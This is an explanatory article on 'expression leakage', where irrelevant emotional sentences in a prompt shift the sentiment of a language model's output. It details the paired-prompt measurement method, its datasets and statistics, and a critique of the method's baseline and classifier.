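# Expression leakage in language models: how irrelevant emotional cues in a prompt change the generated answer

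## What expression leakage is

Expression leakage is the tendency of a language model to carry the mood of an irrelevant sentence in its prompt into the text it writes. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) named the tendency in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* and gave an example. When they had a small model continue the words "The painting reveals", it wrote of a hidden world of ancient civilisations and mystical creatures, lost to time. When they put the sentence "She received an angry phone call" before the same words, the model wrote that the painting reveals a dark secret about her husband's past. The second continuation is darker, even though the phone call has nothing to do with the painting.

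The paper first appeared in August 2025 and was published that September at RANLP, a conference on natural language processing, under the slightly longer title *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting the Teardrops?* (2025). It covers twelve small, downloadable models from the Llama and Qwen families. In all twelve, the tone moved towards that of the added sentence more often than chance would explain. It appears to be the only study so far that measures the effect directly. "Leakage" also has an older, separate meaning in this field, which is models revealing private data from their training text.

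### How a model continues a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each calculation uses the whole prompt, and no earlier step removes sentences that are irrelevant to the request. Köprü and colleagues point to self-attention, the part of the model that weighs all the earlier tokens against each other when it computes the next one. Self-attention lets a model use distant context, so the word "angry" can also affect what the model says a painting reveals a few words later. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not look inside their models to check it.

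A language model picks tokens partly by chance, which is why researchers call the process sampling. The same prompt can give different continuations on different runs, so establishing leakage takes more than a single pair of outputs like the one about the painting, which only illustrates it.

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that turn a text into those probabilities. The model that wrote about the husband, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, has roughly one billion of them, and the largest models in the study have eight billion. A base model has learned only to continue text. "Instruct" in a model's name means that developers trained it further to follow requests, and the chatbots that most people use are instruction-tuned in this way. Köprü and colleagues tested both kinds and put the instruction "Complete the sentence" before every prompt they wrote by hand.

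What counts as a fault depends partly on whether the model is a base model or an instruction-tuned one. If stories tend to follow angry phone calls with dark secrets, then a dark secret is a good prediction, and a base model that produces one has done what it was trained to do. An instruction-tuned model is supposed to serve a request, so one can ask whether the phone call is relevant to that request. The word "leakage" suggests a defect, so it fits instruction-tuned models better than base models, although Köprü and colleagues use it for both.

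Sentiment is the positive, neutral or negative leaning of a text. It is coarser than emotion, since anger and grief are both negative. The model reproduced the negative sentiment of the phone call but not its anger, since a secret in a husband's past is negative without being angry.

### The definition

In their introduction, Köprü and colleagues define expression leakage as a consistent shift in what a model writes, caused by adding emotionally expressive text that is "semantically unrelated" to the rest of the prompt. A shift is consistent only if it appears across many prompts. The abstract instead describes the output as unrelated, saying that models systematically generate emotionally charged expressions that are unrelated to the input. Taken literally, that definition would include gloomy output that nothing in the prompt explains. It would arguably exclude a gloomy continuation that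 matches a gloomy sentence in the prompt, because that continuation is related to the prompt. The introduction's definition is the better one to use because the experiments follow it.

A smaller problem is that the definition is broader than what the study measures. Köprü and colleagues refer to "affective or stylistic drift", but they measure only sentiment, by comparing how strongly a classifier scores two outputs. Their definition would therefore include a model that became more formal after reading a formal sentence, but their data don't cover that kind of change.

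Expression leakage builds on the idea of semantic leakage, which Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) described in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. When GPT-4o was told that a man likes yellow and asked for his job, it made him a school bus driver. They defined semantic leakage as an "undue influence" of the meaning of words in the prompt on the generated text, where "undue" means that the output is more closely related to the prompt than one would expect in natural text. Köprü and colleagues adopted the design of comparing outputs with and without the irrelevant material, but their definition has no "undue" condition and counts any consistent shift in sentiment, including one that a human writer would also have made.

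### Unintended generalisation

Köprü and colleagues call both kinds of leakage forms of unintended generalisation. They don't define the phrase, but generalisation can sensibly be read as applying a regularity from the training text to text the model has never seen. One such regularity is that mood usually carries over from one sentence to the next. For example, an account of a funeral seldom turns cheerful in its second sentence. Learning this helps a model predict the next token. On this reading, the generalisation is unintended when the model applies the regularity where the request gives no reason for it, as with the phone call and the painting.

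In reviews, neighbouring sentences tend to share the same sentiment. *Analysis of opinionated text for opinion mining* (Paramesha and Ravishankar, 2016) tabulates how often each sentiment follows each other one in 3,836 sentences from 294 reviews of books, DVDs, music, electronics and video games. The table gives shares of all pairs of neighbouring sentences, from which the following rates can be calculated. After a positive sentence, the next one is positive about 62% of the time, although only 24% of all the sentences are positive. After a negative sentence, the next is negative about 67% of the time, compared with 34% of sentences overall. Direct reversals are rare, with a negative sentence following about 11% of positive ones and a positive sentence following about 5% of negative ones.

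Kanayama and Nasukawa, of IBM Research in Tokyo, relied on the same pattern, which they call "context coherency", to build a dictionary of positive and negative expressions without labelled examples. Their principle was that neighbouring clauses tend to express the same sentiment. *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019) calls this an oversimplification, though one that dominated a branch of sentiment research for almost a decade. Writers regularly switch between praise and criticism, and a "but" in the middle of a review often marks the switch.

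The review figures also make the principle look stronger than it is. A reviewer usually writes about one product and has one verdict on it, so two neighbouring sentences will often agree in sentiment simply because they express the same verdict. In the painting prompt, no shared verdict connects the phone call to the painting. The figures make it credible that a model would learn to carry mood forward, but they come from 294 reviews, not from any model's training text, and nobody has traced expression leakage back to the tendency of neighbouring sentences to agree.

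A more charitable reading of the example is that the model may take the two adjacent sentences as one story about one woman, so it makes the painting about her troubles. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested a similar idea for word meanings by giving the irrelevant fact to a different person (Henry likes koalas, and the model has to name Michael's favourite food). All nine models still leaked, which counts against the idea that a model leaks only because it is building a profile of one person. Nobody has run the matching comparison for sentiment, though some of the hand-written prompts of Köprü and colleagues do involve two people. In one, "I lost my keys on the way here" precedes "Her passion is". It is harder to settle whether an added sentence is ever truly irrelevant to the one after it, and this affects how much the measured rates can show.

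### What is said and how it is said

Köprü and colleagues distinguish expression leakage, which alters how a model says something, from semantic leakage, which alters what it says. This distinction would be useful if it held, and their own sample outputs are a good way to test it. The table below gives the continuations of "The painting reveals" that they printed for two instruction-tuned models, with the label they gave each added sentence.

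| Sentence in front | Label | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | "a hidden world of ancient civilizations and mystical creatures" (shortened) | the same words |
| She found a long-lost letter in her attic. | positive | "a hidden message that had been encoded on it for decades" | "she has always low place" |
| She checked the time on her watch. | neutral | "a faint message that read 'I was here'" | "a hidden message within it" |
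| She received an angry phone call. | negative | "a dark secret about her husband's past" | "she had been burglarized" |

In the bottom row, the added sentence changed the subject as well as the tone. Llama replaced the ancient civilisations with a marriage, and Qwen replaced them with a burglary. Both continuations are more negative than the one about the lost world. If only the tone had changed, the models would have kept the civilisations and described them in bleaker words, perhaps as a ruined world whose peoples died in misery. The new content also draws on the added sentence, because the woman in "her husband" and "she had been burglarized" comes from the phone call and appears nowhere in the bare opening.

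The row with the letter weakly suggests the opposite confusion, with meaning leaking in an example meant to show leakage of mood. After a sentence about a long-lost letter, which is a kind of message, the painting reveals a message that had been there for decades. But both models also produced a message after the sentence about the watch, and a watch has nothing to do with messages. The word "hidden" also appears in the continuation of the bare opening. Perhaps paintings often reveal hidden messages in the stories these models learned from. "Decades" may come partly from "long-lost", but one output can't settle that.

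The examples illustrate negative leakage much better than positive leakage. In the positive row, an encoded message is not obviously more cheerful than a world of mystical creatures, and Qwen's continuation is barely readable as English.

The top row shows two models from different developers giving identical continuations of the bare opening. Because of how sampling works, a mistake in preparing the table is more likely than coincidence. If so, Qwen's actual continuation is unknown, and readers cannot tell how far the burglary departs from it. This doubt makes the Llama column the safer illustration.

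The outputs therefore don't fit a simple contrast between what is said and how it is said. Models, like human writers, often make a passage darker by putting darker things in it. It is better to separate the two kinds of leakage by whether the output resembles the irrelevant material in subject or in emotion. "She had been burglarized" is negative, like the angry phone call, but burglary has no special connection with telephones. This is expression leakage with a change of content, and apart from the borrowed "she" it shows little semantic leakage. If the painting had revealed a man shouting into a receiver, the output would have shown both kinds.

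Köprü and colleagues describe the relationship between expression leakage and semantic leakage inconsistently. In their introduction, they say the two "differ fundamentally". They then call expression leakage a "novel subclass of semantic leakage" in their review of earlier work, define it as an extension of semantic leakage in their methods section, and say in their conclusion that it complements semantic leakage. A subclass cannot differ fundamentally from the class it belongs to. Whether expression leakage is a subclass depends on how broadly one defines "semantic". If the unpleasantness of "angry" is part of the word's meaning, as it surely is, then a model that passes it on has leaked meaning, and expression leakage is a subclass. If "semantic" refers only to subject matter, the two are distinct, though they can occur together. Köprü and colleagues also report that models with high rates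 of one kind of leakage tend to have high rates of the other. That would be a real discovery if the two are separate phenomena, but it is close to what one should expect if one is a subclass of the other.

Narrower definitions avoid the dispute in practice. Expression leakage is a shift in the sentiment of generated text towards the sentiment of an irrelevant sentence in the prompt, while semantic leakage is a shift in the text's content towards the meaning of an irrelevant word or concept. Both shifts are relative to what the model writes without the irrelevant material, and a single output may show both.

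### Leakage and appropriate tone

Much tone-matching is desirable, and developers aim for it. A user who tells a chatbot that her mother has died and asks about the funeral should not get a breezy answer. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an announcement about the document that sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models adhere to such documents, lists expressing empathy among the traits that OpenAI specifies. A model that never responded to the mood of its prompt would not meet this standard.

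Whether emotion in a reply counts as leakage depends on what the user asked for. Suppose a user mentions that he has just lost his job and asks for a short description of his flat for a letting website. A word of sympathy at the start of the reply is appropriate because it is addressed to him. But if the model describes the flat as dim and cramped, when it would have called it cosy without the remark about the job, the sentiment has leaked into a text that was supposed to be about the flat and for strangers to read. A sentiment classifier that scored the whole reply could not separate this fault from the sympathy, because it may rate both as negative.

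The same output can be a fault or a success depending on the request. If someone had asked for the next line of a short story, a painting that betrays the husband straight after an angry phone call would be competent plotting. Gonen and colleagues similarly regard the implications of semantic leakage as dependent on the user and the application, and not necessarily good or bad. Köprü and colleagues ask the model only to complete a sentence, without indicating whether the two sentences belong to one story. Most questions of sympathy therefore don't arise, since hardly anyone expects condolences from a sentence about a painting. The model also has to guess what kind of text it is completing.

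## How the paired-prompt experiment works

Köprü and colleagues measure expression leakage by comparing two continuations of the same few words. A model continues the words first on their own (the control prompt), then with one extra sentence in front (a test prompt). A separate program, the sentiment classifier, rates both continuations. If the inserted sentence is negative and the second continuation scores more negative than the first, the pair counts as leakage.

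The control prompt is necessary because an opening often leads to positive or negative continuations on its own. Most natural ways of finishing "Her passion is" are cheerful, so a cheerful continuation after a cheerful sentence is little evidence of leakage until one knows how cheerful the continuation would have been without that sentence.

### The hand-written prompts

The smaller of the two test sets is HEXL, short for "Human-generated EXpression Leakage dataset". It has 60 control prompts. For each of them, Köprü and colleagues wrote three sentences to insert, one positive, one neutral and one negative, which makes 180 test prompts. One complete set has the control prompt "Her passion is", and each of these sentences goes in front of it in turn:

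| Inserted sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| I received a heartfelt compliment from a stranger. | positive |
| I walked down the hallway. | neutral |
| I lost my keys on the way here. | negative |

The published examples describe minor events, such as losing keys, missing a bus or receiving an unexpected gift. Some of the openings are poorly worded. One control prompt, "The music sounded is", is ungrammatical. The same error appears in all four prompts of that set, so it shouldn't favour any one sentiment, though it may make the continuations stranger.

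Köprü and colleagues labelled each inserted sentence by majority vote among themselves. They wanted the sentences to be about equally long because earlier research had found that a sentence's length affects its sentiment, and because a longer insertion gives the model more irrelevant material to pick up. The paper is inconsistent about whether they controlled length while writing. In one passage they report using similar numbers of tokens, and in another they report setting no restriction. The average lengths are still fairly close, at 9.40 tokens for negative sentences, 9.35 for positive ones and 8.48 for neutral ones.

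To check the automatic method, three annotators with backgrounds in linguistics read some continuations of the control and test prompts without knowing which sentiment the inserted sentence had. They judged whether its emotion had influenced the text, and they agreed more than 85% of the time in every category. The leak rates themselves come from the classifier.

### The automatically built prompts

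Writing prompts by hand is slow, so Köprü and colleagues also developed a way to generate them from web text. They used it to build AEXL, the "Automatically Generated Expression Leakage Data Set", which has 200 control prompts and 600 test prompts.

The experiment takes its sentences from *high-quality-english-sentences*, a collection of between one and ten million English sentences that agentlans published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The sentences come from two large bodies of filtered web text, C4 and FineWeb. A sentiment model scores how likely each sentence is to be positive, neutral or negative. For each sentiment, the procedure keeps the highest-scoring sentences and samples from them at random, with higher-scoring sentences more likely to be chosen.

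The procedure uses some of the neutral sentences as neutral insertions and cuts others short to make control prompts. In an invented example, "The library moved its map collection to the second floor" might become "The library moved its". Finally, the procedure puts a positive, a neutral and a negative sentence separately in front of each control prompt, as in HEXL.

The paper doesn't give the number of sentences kept or sampled, or name the sentiment model used to choose them. The weighting by score probably makes little difference. In a collection of millions, the top few thousand sentences for any sentiment are likely to have scores close to 1, and a sentence with a score of 0.99 is only about 2% more likely to be drawn than one with 0.97. Taking only the top of the list matters more, because it selects sentences that a classifier scores as clear-cut, while a person who writes "I lost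 my keys on the way here" is trying to express something milder.

The insertions in AEXL also vary more in length, averaging 12.70 tokens for negative, 15.70 for neutral and 9.80 for positive. Negative insertions are about 30% longer than positive ones, so a difference between their results could be partly due to length. Köprü and colleagues suggest that neutral sentences on the web are longer, and that people instinctively make examples uniform when writing them by hand.

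### Generating the continuations

Each model continues each prompt ten times. Across both test sets, this produces 10,400 continuations per model and almost 125,000 for all twelve models, so the researchers wanted a program to score them.

Two of the settings limit which tokens the model may use. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, considers only the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold, here 0.9. Suppose that after "The painting reveals" a model gives "a" a probability of 0.55, "the" 0.20, "that" 0.10 and "her" 0.06 (these numbers are invented). These add up to 0.91, so the program picks one of the four. The group grows when the probability is spread across more tokens. According to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced the method, the group usually contains between one and a thousand tokens. Top-k sampling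 restricts the choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens, which Köprü and colleagues set at 50.

Both limits exist because a language model gives some probability to every token, including absurd ones. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes how sampling from all tokens can produce text that is incoherent or unrelated to the subject. Such text would add noise to a study of leakage. With the limits in place, an inserted sentence can change the output by making a permitted token more likely or by bringing an excluded token, such as "dark", into the permitted group.

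A repetition penalty of 1.1 makes the model slightly less likely to reuse tokens. In the Hugging Face software the researchers used, the penalty also applies to tokens in the prompt, so the model is slightly less likely to copy words from the inserted sentence. Each continuation can have at most 128 tokens. The paper doesn't report the temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours the most likely tokens. It presents all these settings as those for measuring semantic leakage, but it gives no others, so they presumably apply to expression leakage too.

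### The sentiment classifier

The classifier scores only the first sentence of each continuation. If the model repeats the prompt before continuing it, the researchers remove the repetition so that the classifier doesn't rate their words along with the model's. The paper lists selecting the first sentence before removing the prompt. In that order, if a model repeated a whole test prompt, the first sentence would be "I lost my keys on the way here", and the continuation would be lost. The researchers' code may well handle this case, but the paper doesn't explain how.

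The cleaned sentence then goes to a classifier from Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020), in *TweetEval*, a set of standard tests for classifying tweets. They started with RoBERTa, a language model suited to analysing text, trained it further on 60 million English tweets, and then trained it on about 45,000 tweets already labelled negative, neutral or positive. The classifier returns a probability for each of the three labels, and the three add up to 1. Its download page, Cardiff NLP's *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis*, gives the example of "Good night" followed by a smiling emoji, for which the probabilities are 0.8466 for positive, 0.1458 for neutral and 0.0076 for negative.

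Köprü and colleagues chose a classifier trained on tweets because language models sometimes produce emojis and emoticons, which they expected such a classifier to handle better than one trained on more formal text. This is sensible for chatbots but may not matter much here, since none of the sample continuations in the paper contains an emoji. The extra training on tweets also made only a small difference in tests by Barbieri and colleagues. Averaged over the three labels, the retrained classifier recognised 72.6% of the tweets that had each label, compared with 71.3% for RoBERTa without the 60 million tweets and about 33% for guessing.

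The classifier misjudges more than a quarter of tweets, and Köprü and colleagues call it a "biased estimator". The paired design cancels errors that affect the control and test generations equally. If the classifier rates all sentences about paintings as slightly too negative, for example, the comparison between the two generations is unaffected. Errors that affect only one of them remain.

### From probabilities to a leak rate

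Each comparison gets a score of 1 or 0, according to this rule:

EL = 1 if P_test[l] > P_ctl[l], and EL = 0 otherwise

Here *l* is the sentiment of the inserted sentence, P_test[l] is the probability of that sentiment in the test generation, and P_ctl[l] is its probability in the control generation. The formula uses only the two "negative" probabilities when the inserted sentence is about the lost keys, and only the two "positive" ones when it is the compliment.

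The expression leak rate, which the paper writes as μ_EL, is the average of these scores over all N comparisons in a test set:

μ_EL = (EL_1 + EL_2 + … + EL_N) / N

A model that always shifts towards the inserted sentiment has a rate of 1. If the inserted sentences had no effect, the test generation should score higher about half the time by chance, so Köprü and colleagues treat a rate of 0.5 as no leakage.

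The average covers only positive and negative insertions. Köprü and colleagues exclude neutral ones, reasoning that they resemble the control prompt and that the semantic leak rate already captures their effect. This reduces the number of test prompts in the average from 180 to 120 in HEXL and from 600 to 400 in AEXL.

Köprü and colleagues score a tie as 0, whereas Gonen and colleagues scored it as 0.5 in their rule for word meanings. A tie occurs whenever the model writes the same continuation with and without the inserted sentence. Two different continuations almost never get exactly the same probability. Scoring ties as 0 pulls the average slightly below 0.5 for a model that doesn't leak at all.

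### A worked example

Suppose a model continues the prompt "Her passion is" with "photography, and she takes her camera everywhere". If "I lost my keys on the way here" comes before this prompt, the model instead writes "the one thing she has left". Both continuations and all the probabilities below are invented.

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control generation | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
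| Test generation, after the lost keys | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The inserted sentence is negative, so the score depends on which generation has the higher probability of being negative. The test generation does, at 0.31 against 0.03, so the score is 1. This is true even though the classifier gives the test generation a higher probability of being neutral than negative. A rise from 0.03 to 0.04 would also have scored 1, because the size of the change doesn't affect the score.

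The next table adds five more comparisons, using prompts from the paper and, again, invented probabilities. Each probability is for the sentiment of the inserted sentence.

| Control prompt | Inserted sentence | Control | Test | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her passion is | lost keys (negative) | 0.03 | 0.31 | +0.28 | 1 |
| Her passion is | compliment (positive) | 0.62 | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0 |
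| The music sounded is | missed bus (negative) | 0.10 | 0.22 | +0.12 | 1 |
| The music sounded is | unexpected gift (positive) | 0.45 | 0.66 | +0.21 | 1 |
| The painting reveals | angry phone call (negative) | 0.05 | 0.52 | +0.47 | 1 |
| The painting reveals | long-lost letter (positive) | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0 |

Four of the six comparisons score 1, so the leak rate is 4/6, or about 0.67. The compliment scores 0 because the continuation after it, though fairly cheerful, is slightly less cheerful than the one generated without it.

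### The Wilcoxon test

A rate of 0.67 from six comparisons could easily be luck. To rule luck out, Köprü and colleagues apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences between each test generation and its control generation:

d_j = P_test,j − P_ctl,j

The test ranks the figures in the "Difference" column above by size, ignoring whether they are rises or falls. In the example, the smallest change, a fall of 0.04, gets rank 1, the fall of 0.09 gets rank 2, and the four rises get ranks 3 to 6. The ranks of the rises add up to 18, out of a possible 21.

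If the inserted sentences had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be a rise or a fall. Six differences can form 64 patterns of rises and falls, and in five of these the rises total 18 or more. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong, is therefore 5/64, or about 0.08. Köprü and colleagues require a p-value below 0.001. No set of six differences could meet that threshold, and a set of ten could meet it only if all ten were rises.

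The test is one-sided, so only a shift towards the inserted sentiment counts as evidence. Unlike the leak rate, it takes some account of the size of the changes. If the two falls in the example had been the largest of the six changes, the leak rate would still be 0.67, but the p-value would be about 0.58, which is no evidence of leakage. The researchers chose this test because it doesn't require the differences to follow a bell curve, as the more common t-test does.

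In their results, Köprü and colleagues write that they used the test to assess differences in leakage between models, but their formula compares one model's output with and without the inserted sentence. A tiny p-value is therefore good evidence that the sentiment of a model's output shifts towards that of the inserted sentences, but no evidence that the model leaks more than another one.

### What happens to the ten continuations

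The worked example uses one continuation per prompt, but the experiment produced ten. Köprü and colleagues write only that the ten allow "instance-level aggregation", without explaining how they combined them. They could have paired each test continuation with a control continuation, which would give 1,200 comparisons on HEXL, or first averaged the ten probabilities for each prompt, which would give 120.

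The published p-values suggest that each test used 120 comparisons rather than 1,200. Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, has a leak rate of 0.73 on HEXL and a p-value of about 9 in a billion. A simpler test that only counts rises and falls gives a p-value of about 2 in ten million for 88 rises out of 120, which is the same rate. The Wilcoxon test usually detects a consistent shift more easily, so the published p-value is about what one would expect from 120 comparisons. With 1,200 comparisons and the same rate, the simpler test gives a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰, far below the published one.

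If the researchers did average first, the leak rate describes a model's typical behaviour over ten attempts, not what a user would see in a single reply. Averaging removes much of the randomness of sampling, so a small but steady shift shows up in more of the comparisons. Suppose that for every prompt a single test generation beats a single control generation 60% of the time, which gives a leak rate of 0.60. If the scores follow a bell curve, comparing averages of ten generations instead would raise the same model's leak rate to about 0.79.

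## What the leak rate can and cannot show

The leak rate is how often a continuation scores higher on a sentiment when the opening follows a sentence with that sentiment than when the opening stands alone. Köprü and colleagues interpret it as a measure of the mood that a model carries over from irrelevant text. The weakest assumption behind this interpretation is that the opening alone is the right baseline.

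### The missing neutral comparison

A test prompt contains an emotional sentence that its control prompt lacks, which also makes it one sentence longer. An extra sentence can change the continuation even if it isn't emotional. Given only "The painting reveals", a model might write a museum caption. With a sentence about a woman in front, it is more likely to tell a story, and stories contain more good and bad events than captions do, so the continuation becomes less neutral. Since the positive, negative and neutral probabilities add up to 1, a fall in the neutral one raises the sum of the other two.

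The table below shows how this could produce leaks. The sentences come from HEXL, but the probabilities are invented.

| Sentence in front of "The painting reveals" | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (control) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| She checked the time on her watch. (neutral) | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| She received an angry phone call. (negative) | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| She found a long-lost letter in her attic. (positive) | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

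Adding the sentence about the angry phone call raises the negative probability by 0.18 over the control, so that comparison scores 1. Adding the sentence about the pleasant letter raises the positive probability by 0.15, so that comparison also scores 1. But the neutral sentence about the watch raises the negative probability by 0.14 and the positive probability by 0.12. The anger of the phone call therefore adds only 0.04, and the pleasantness of the letter only 0.03. A model that ignored mood but reacted this way to any extra sentence would score 1 on both comparisons, and if it did so on every prompt, its leak rate would be 1.

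Köprü and colleagues leave neutral insertions out of the rate, arguing that they resemble the control. Yet in their own sample outputs, the sentence about the watch made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct drop the lost civilisations from its continuation. The semantic leak rate cannot replace the missing comparison, because it compares meanings. It can show that a continuation moved closer to the subject of watches, but not that it became gloomier or more cheerful.

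A better rule would compare the emotional insertion with the neutral one:

EL = 1 if P_emotional[l] > P_neutral[l], and EL = 0 otherwise

Here *l* is again the sentiment of the emotional sentence, and both probabilities come from test generations. Both prompts now have an extra sentence, so the effect of adding one largely cancels out. The experiment already includes a neutral test prompt for every control prompt, so Köprü and colleagues could calculate this rate without generating more text.

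Research on word meanings has used controls of this kind. Gonen and colleagues also compared mostly with a bare opening, but they wrote controls of similar length and structure for some of their longer prompts. One test prompt mentions a field trip to the zoo, and its control mentions only a field trip. Chen and colleagues used such controls throughout their test of gender stereotypes. They compared "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" with "Someone was walking down the street", and asked the model for the person's likely gender. Across nine models, places and activities associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Because the control also describes someone out walking, simply adding a first sentence can't explain the rise.

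Even this design may misstate the leak rate for positive or negative insertions taken separately. Chen and colleagues found that gender-neutral concepts also pushed their models slightly towards female words. The push cancels out in an average over male and female concepts, but it can distort the figure for either gender alone. Similarly, if any added sentence makes continuations slightly more negative, negative insertions will appear to leak more than they do and positive ones less, while the average of the two may hardly change. This matters because Köprü and colleagues report that negative insertions leak more than positive ones.

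The size and direction of the error are unknown. An extra sentence might instead make continuations more neutral, perhaps by steering the model towards plain narration, in which case the published rates would be too low.

### Frequency without size

A model can have a high leak rate while barely changing its tone. Suppose one model shifts towards the inserted sentiment on 80% of prompts, typically by 0.02, and another shifts on 65% of prompts, typically by 0.30. A reader would probably notice the shift only in the second model, even though the first has the higher leak rate.

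Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct probably differ in this way. In the published figures, both have a leak rate of 0.66 on AEXL, but their p-values are about 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁵. If each test used 400 comparisons, one for every emotional prompt, a test that only counted rises and falls would give both models a p-value of roughly 10⁻¹⁰. The Wilcoxon test also ranks the changes by size, so the smaller p-value for Llama-3.2-1B implies that its rises tended to be larger than its falls, and the larger p-value for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct implies the opposite. The two models moved towards the inserted sentiment equally often, but the movement was probably much stronger in Llama-3.2-1B.

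The p-values can't replace a measure of effect size, because they also shrink as the number of comparisons grows. AEXL has over three times as many prompts as HEXL. Llama-3.2-3B has a lower leak rate on AEXL (0.64 against 0.75 on HEXL), but its p-value there is smaller by more than ten orders of magnitude.

The simplest remedy would be to publish the average difference between test and control generations. Köprü and colleagues must have calculated the individual differences, since the Wilcoxon test is computed from them. Even an average would need careful interpretation, because the classifier estimates the probability that a text is negative, not how negative it is. "He missed his train and was annoyed" may get nearly the same score as an account of a fatal crash, because both are plainly negative. A rise from 0.30 to 0.60 therefore means that the negative mood became easier to recognise,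 but not necessarily more intense.

### The no-leakage point

A rate of 0.5 means no leakage only if ties are rare. If a share *t* of the comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, the rate is (1 − *t*)/2. With 10% ties, a model that doesn't leak would score 0.45.

This error makes leakage harder to detect, so it can't explain the published results, none of which is below 0.60. It is also probably tiny, because if the researchers averaged ten continuations for each prompt, as their p-values suggest, a tie would require two averages to be exactly equal. The rule for ties matters more for anyone who reuses the formula with one continuation per prompt and a setting that always picks the most likely token, since identical continuations are then common.

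It also makes the two kinds of leakage harder to compare. Köprü and colleagues' formula for semantic leakage scores ties as 0.5, so a model without leakage has a rate of 0.5 however many ties there are. Their results show the two rates side by side, but the values that indicate no leakage can differ slightly.

### The tweet classifier

The classifier was trained on tweets, but the experiment applies it to sentences about paintings and pastimes. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), which used a newer version of the classifier on app store reviews, acknowledges a similar mismatch because reviews can be more formal than tweets. Its researchers checked results by hand to reduce the risk this posed.

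The mismatch may be smaller than it sounds. Barbieri and colleagues found that RoBERTa without the additional 60 million tweets did better on most of their tasks than a model trained only on Twitter text. They suggest this is partly because formal writing is also common on Twitter. The classifier also scores one sentence at a time here, and a sentence is close to the length of a tweet.

*Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (2023), which compared two classifiers with human labels on 1,000 tweets, gives some idea of the direction of the classifier's errors. One of the two was Twitter-roBERTa, though several versions of the classifier share that name. It labelled more tweets positive and fewer negative than people did, and a similar share neutral. The paired comparison would remove most of a steady positive bias, which would affect control and test generations alike, but not a bias that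 varies with the text. For instance, if the classifier tends to miss understated gloom, a real leak of that kind may go uncounted. Labelled tweets are also a poor guide to its errors on the output of very small models, which includes phrases such as "she has always low place". The word "low" could easily sway the score even though the phrase has no clear meaning.

For AEXL, the same tweet classifier probably chose the inserted sentences and scored the results. Köprü and colleagues don't name the sentiment model that selected the sentences, but they describe both it and the scoring model as a "biased estimator", and the tweet classifier is the only sentiment classifier they name.

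Using the same classifier to select the insertions and measure the leak would not be fully circular, because it scores only the continuation when measuring the leak. But a leaked topic could be counted as leaked sentiment. Suppose the classifier treats the word "hospital" as negative wherever it appears. It would then tend to select sentences about hospitals as negative insertions. If a model went on to write "The library moved its books to the new hospital", the classifier would give that sentence a raised negative probability, although the sentence isn't gloomy and the model picked up only the topic.

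HEXL avoids the selection problem because people wrote and labelled its insertions. Its leak rates run from 0.65 to 0.77, so the choice of sentences for AEXL can't fully explain the effect. But the same classifier scores both datasets, and it could mistake a text's subject for its mood in HEXL too. Rescoring the continuations with a classifier trained on different text would show how much the rates depend on the classifier.

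### Length

The insertions in AEXL are uneven in length, which could account for part of any difference it shows between negative and positive moods. This also weakens the neutral comparison proposed above. The neutral sentences average 15.7 tokens and the positive ones only 9.8, so swapping one for the other changes length as well as mood. HEXL is better for both comparisons, although it has fewer than a third as many prompts.

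Nobody has shown how length affects expression leakage, so we can't correct the AEXL figures for differences in length. A longer insertion might leak more because it contains more emotional words, or less because those words are further from the opening that the model has to continue. It would have been easier to match the lengths when choosing the sentences, since AEXL draws on a collection of at least a million, more than enough to find 200 of each sentiment with the same spread of lengths.

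### The human check

Köprü and colleagues write that their automatic evaluation "correlates well with human judgment", but the August version of the paper gives no correlation coefficient or other figure comparing the classifier's scores with people's. They repeat the claim in the abstract of the conference version, again without a number.

The paper reports agreement above 85%, but this is agreement between annotators, who could agree with each other and still disagree with the classifier. The percentage is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often the annotators found leakage. If two annotators each reported leakage at random in half of the cases, they would agree 50% of the time, and 85% would be impressive. If each reported it at random in 90% of the cases, they would agree 82% of the time, and 85% would mean very little. The paper also doesn't report how many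 continuations the annotators read.

Blinding the annotators was sensible, because they might have looked for anger if they knew that the inserted sentence was angry. But someone who doesn't know which sentiment was inserted can judge whether one text is gloomier than another, but not whether it moved towards the inserted sentiment. The researchers presumably matched the judgements with the insertions afterwards, though they don't explain how.

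Gonen and colleagues published a fuller check of the measure on which this one is based. Two native English speakers, who didn't know the purpose of the study, read 109 pairs of control and test generations from each of two models. For each pair, they chose the text more closely related to a given word, or neither. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of judgements rank the cases identically and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.68 between the two people, but only 0.39 between the people and one of the automatic measures. The semantic leak rate for Llama-3-70B-Instruct was 66.7% by the human judgements and 71.2% to 77.3% by the automatic measures.

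Sentiment may be easier to score automatically than closeness of meaning, so the figures for expression leakage could be better than these, but they could also be worse. The earlier check does show that a leak can be real on average even when the automatic score is unreliable for any single pair of texts.

### Is a matching mood a fault?

All the problems so far concern whether the rate accurately measures a shift in mood. One could also accept that the shift is real but object that it isn't a defect.

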